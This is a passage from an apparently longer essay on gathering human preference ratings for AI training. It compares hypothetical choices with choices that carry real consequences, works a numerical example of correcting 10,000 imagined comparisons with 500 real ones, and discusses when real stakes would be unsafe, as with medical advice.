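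| Repeated items | ChatGPT users who judged the same pairs three days apart | Paying twice for the same pair |
| Confidence reports | The same ChatGPT users, who could say "slightly better" or "much better" | A few seconds per comparison |
| A small real sample used to correct a large imagined one | Snacks and online loans | Arranging real consequences |

Only the first and last of these use a real stake. In the first, a rater who needs a cover letter might see how two systems had answered three similar requests, then choose which system will write hers. She should receive only that system's letter, because if she received both, she could choose carelessly and use the better one. PRISM participants had a weaker stake of this kind in the scores they gave.

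With this design, a developer learns which system people would rather use, but learns less about individual responses. The developer also can't decide what raters need help with, so the method will produce many cover letters and few questions about rare illnesses. The method is no use if the rater can't tell from the examples which system makes fewer mistakes.

A "no preference" button lets raters avoid inventing an opinion, as a "don't know" option does in surveys. Developers would do better to offer separate buttons for "these are equally good", which is a judgment about the responses, and "I can't tell", which is about the rater. A tired rater may press either button just to move on, so her employer should not pay her less for reading carefully and choosing a response.

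Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking for unstable preferences by repeating items in a later session, rewording some of them and randomising their order. At $1 per comparison, repeating 500 of 10,000 pairs would add $500 to a $10,000 project. Developers could then give less weight to answers that change for no good reason.

Confidence reports are even easier to collect, but a developer should check them against repeated choices before using them as weights. If raters who say "much better" change their choices as often as those who say "slightly better", the wording may reflect how raters like to express themselves rather than how confident they are. Neither confidence reports nor repeated items can correct for a rater who firmly prefers an answer she would regret using.

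### Correcting 10,000 comparisons with 500

Suppose a company has collected 10,000 imagined choices between pairs of answers to tax questions. It picks 500 of the pairs at random and asks the same raters to judge them again with money at stake. As in the tax-form experiment proposed earlier, each of 50 raters judges ten pairs and then has to use one of the answers she preferred.

The company wants to know how much weight raters give to accuracy relative to tone, a ratio that a change of scale does not affect. Suppose the estimates are as follows, where the standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value:

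| Choices | Weight of accuracy relative to tone | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 imagined choices | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Imagined choices on the 500 pairs | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Real choices on the 500 pairs | 0.90 | 0.10 |

On the same 500 pairs, the weight was 0.28 higher when the choice was real. Adding this difference to the estimate from the large sample gives

corrected weight = 0.60 + (0.90 − 0.62) = 0.88

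How precise this is depends on how closely the errors in the two small-sample estimates are related. If ρ is the correlation between them, n is 500, N is 10,000 and s is 0.10, the standard error is

s × √(1 + (1 − n/N)(1 − 2ρ))

When choices split about evenly between the two responses, ρ is roughly twice the share of pairs on which raters make the same choice both times, minus one. If that share is 80%, ρ is 0.6 and the standard error is 0.09, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.06. The company can be fairly sure that 0.60 is too low, but not what the right figure is.

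Suppose two of the answers differ as the painkiller answers did, with A more reassuring and B more accurate. A would get 60% of the choices under the original weight and 53% under the corrected weight. At the upper end of the interval, B would be slightly ahead.

The large sample adds surprisingly little to this estimate. The 500 real choices alone have a standard error of 0.10, and the company would need only about 120 more of them to get it down to 0.09. If raters made the same choice on fewer than 75% of the pairs, the simple correction would be less precise than ignoring the imagined choices altogether. At the 68% found among the ChatGPT users, the standard error would be 0.11. (A statistician can avoid making the estimate worse by giving the imagined choices less weight.)

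Real choices may also be cheaper than they seem. If a comparison costs $1 and each completed tax form costs another $20, the 500 real comparisons cost $1,500, or $3 each. At that price, the $10,000 the company spent on imagined comparisons would buy about 3,300 real ones, reducing the standard error to about 0.04. This assumes the comparisons are independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger if each rater made many of them.

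Correcting a large sample of imagined choices therefore makes most sense for a company that already has one or can arrange only a few real choices. The large sample also helps with rare features. If only 1% of the pairs differ in whether an answer contains a joke, the 500 real comparisons include about five such pairs, and the 10,000 imagined ones about 100. But five pairs are too few to show whether people value jokes differently when they have to use the answer.

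### When real consequences would do harm

A rater's choice has consequences only if she might have to use the worse answer. That risk is acceptable for a practice tax form or a cover letter she can edit, but not for advice about combining two medicines. Her consent doesn't solve the problem, because it's possible that neither she nor the researcher knows which answer is dangerous.

A pharmacist could first check both answers and remove any unsafe ones. The raters could then choose between safe answers for a condition they really have. But this would exclude the dangerous mistakes, which are the ones a developer most needs raters to notice. Experts and medical evidence would be a better guide to those than anyone's preference.

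Pretending that a choice is real, as the researchers did in the experiment with mice, is also a poor solution. If a company told raters that they would have to follow an answer and then stopped them, it would frighten some of them. Others would learn not to believe the company and would treat later choices as hypothetical.

Some questions can't reasonably be tested with real outcomes. Nobody can test a rater's judgment of weapon instructions by having someone follow them. The outcome of an answer about pensions may not be known for 30 years, long after the model has gone out of use. Developers can sometimes simulate the outcome and ask raters to judge the answer in hindsight, but only if they know enough to simulate it well.

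Small stakes may not be a good substitute for large ones. Paying a rater $10 for a good investment choice gives her a reason to think about $10, not about someone's life savings. Holt and Laury's lotteries suggest that a correction based on small sums could leave the model's advice too risky. A company that measures the gap on tax forms and applies the correction to medical answers also assumes that raters misjudge both in the same way, and it may have no safe way to check this.
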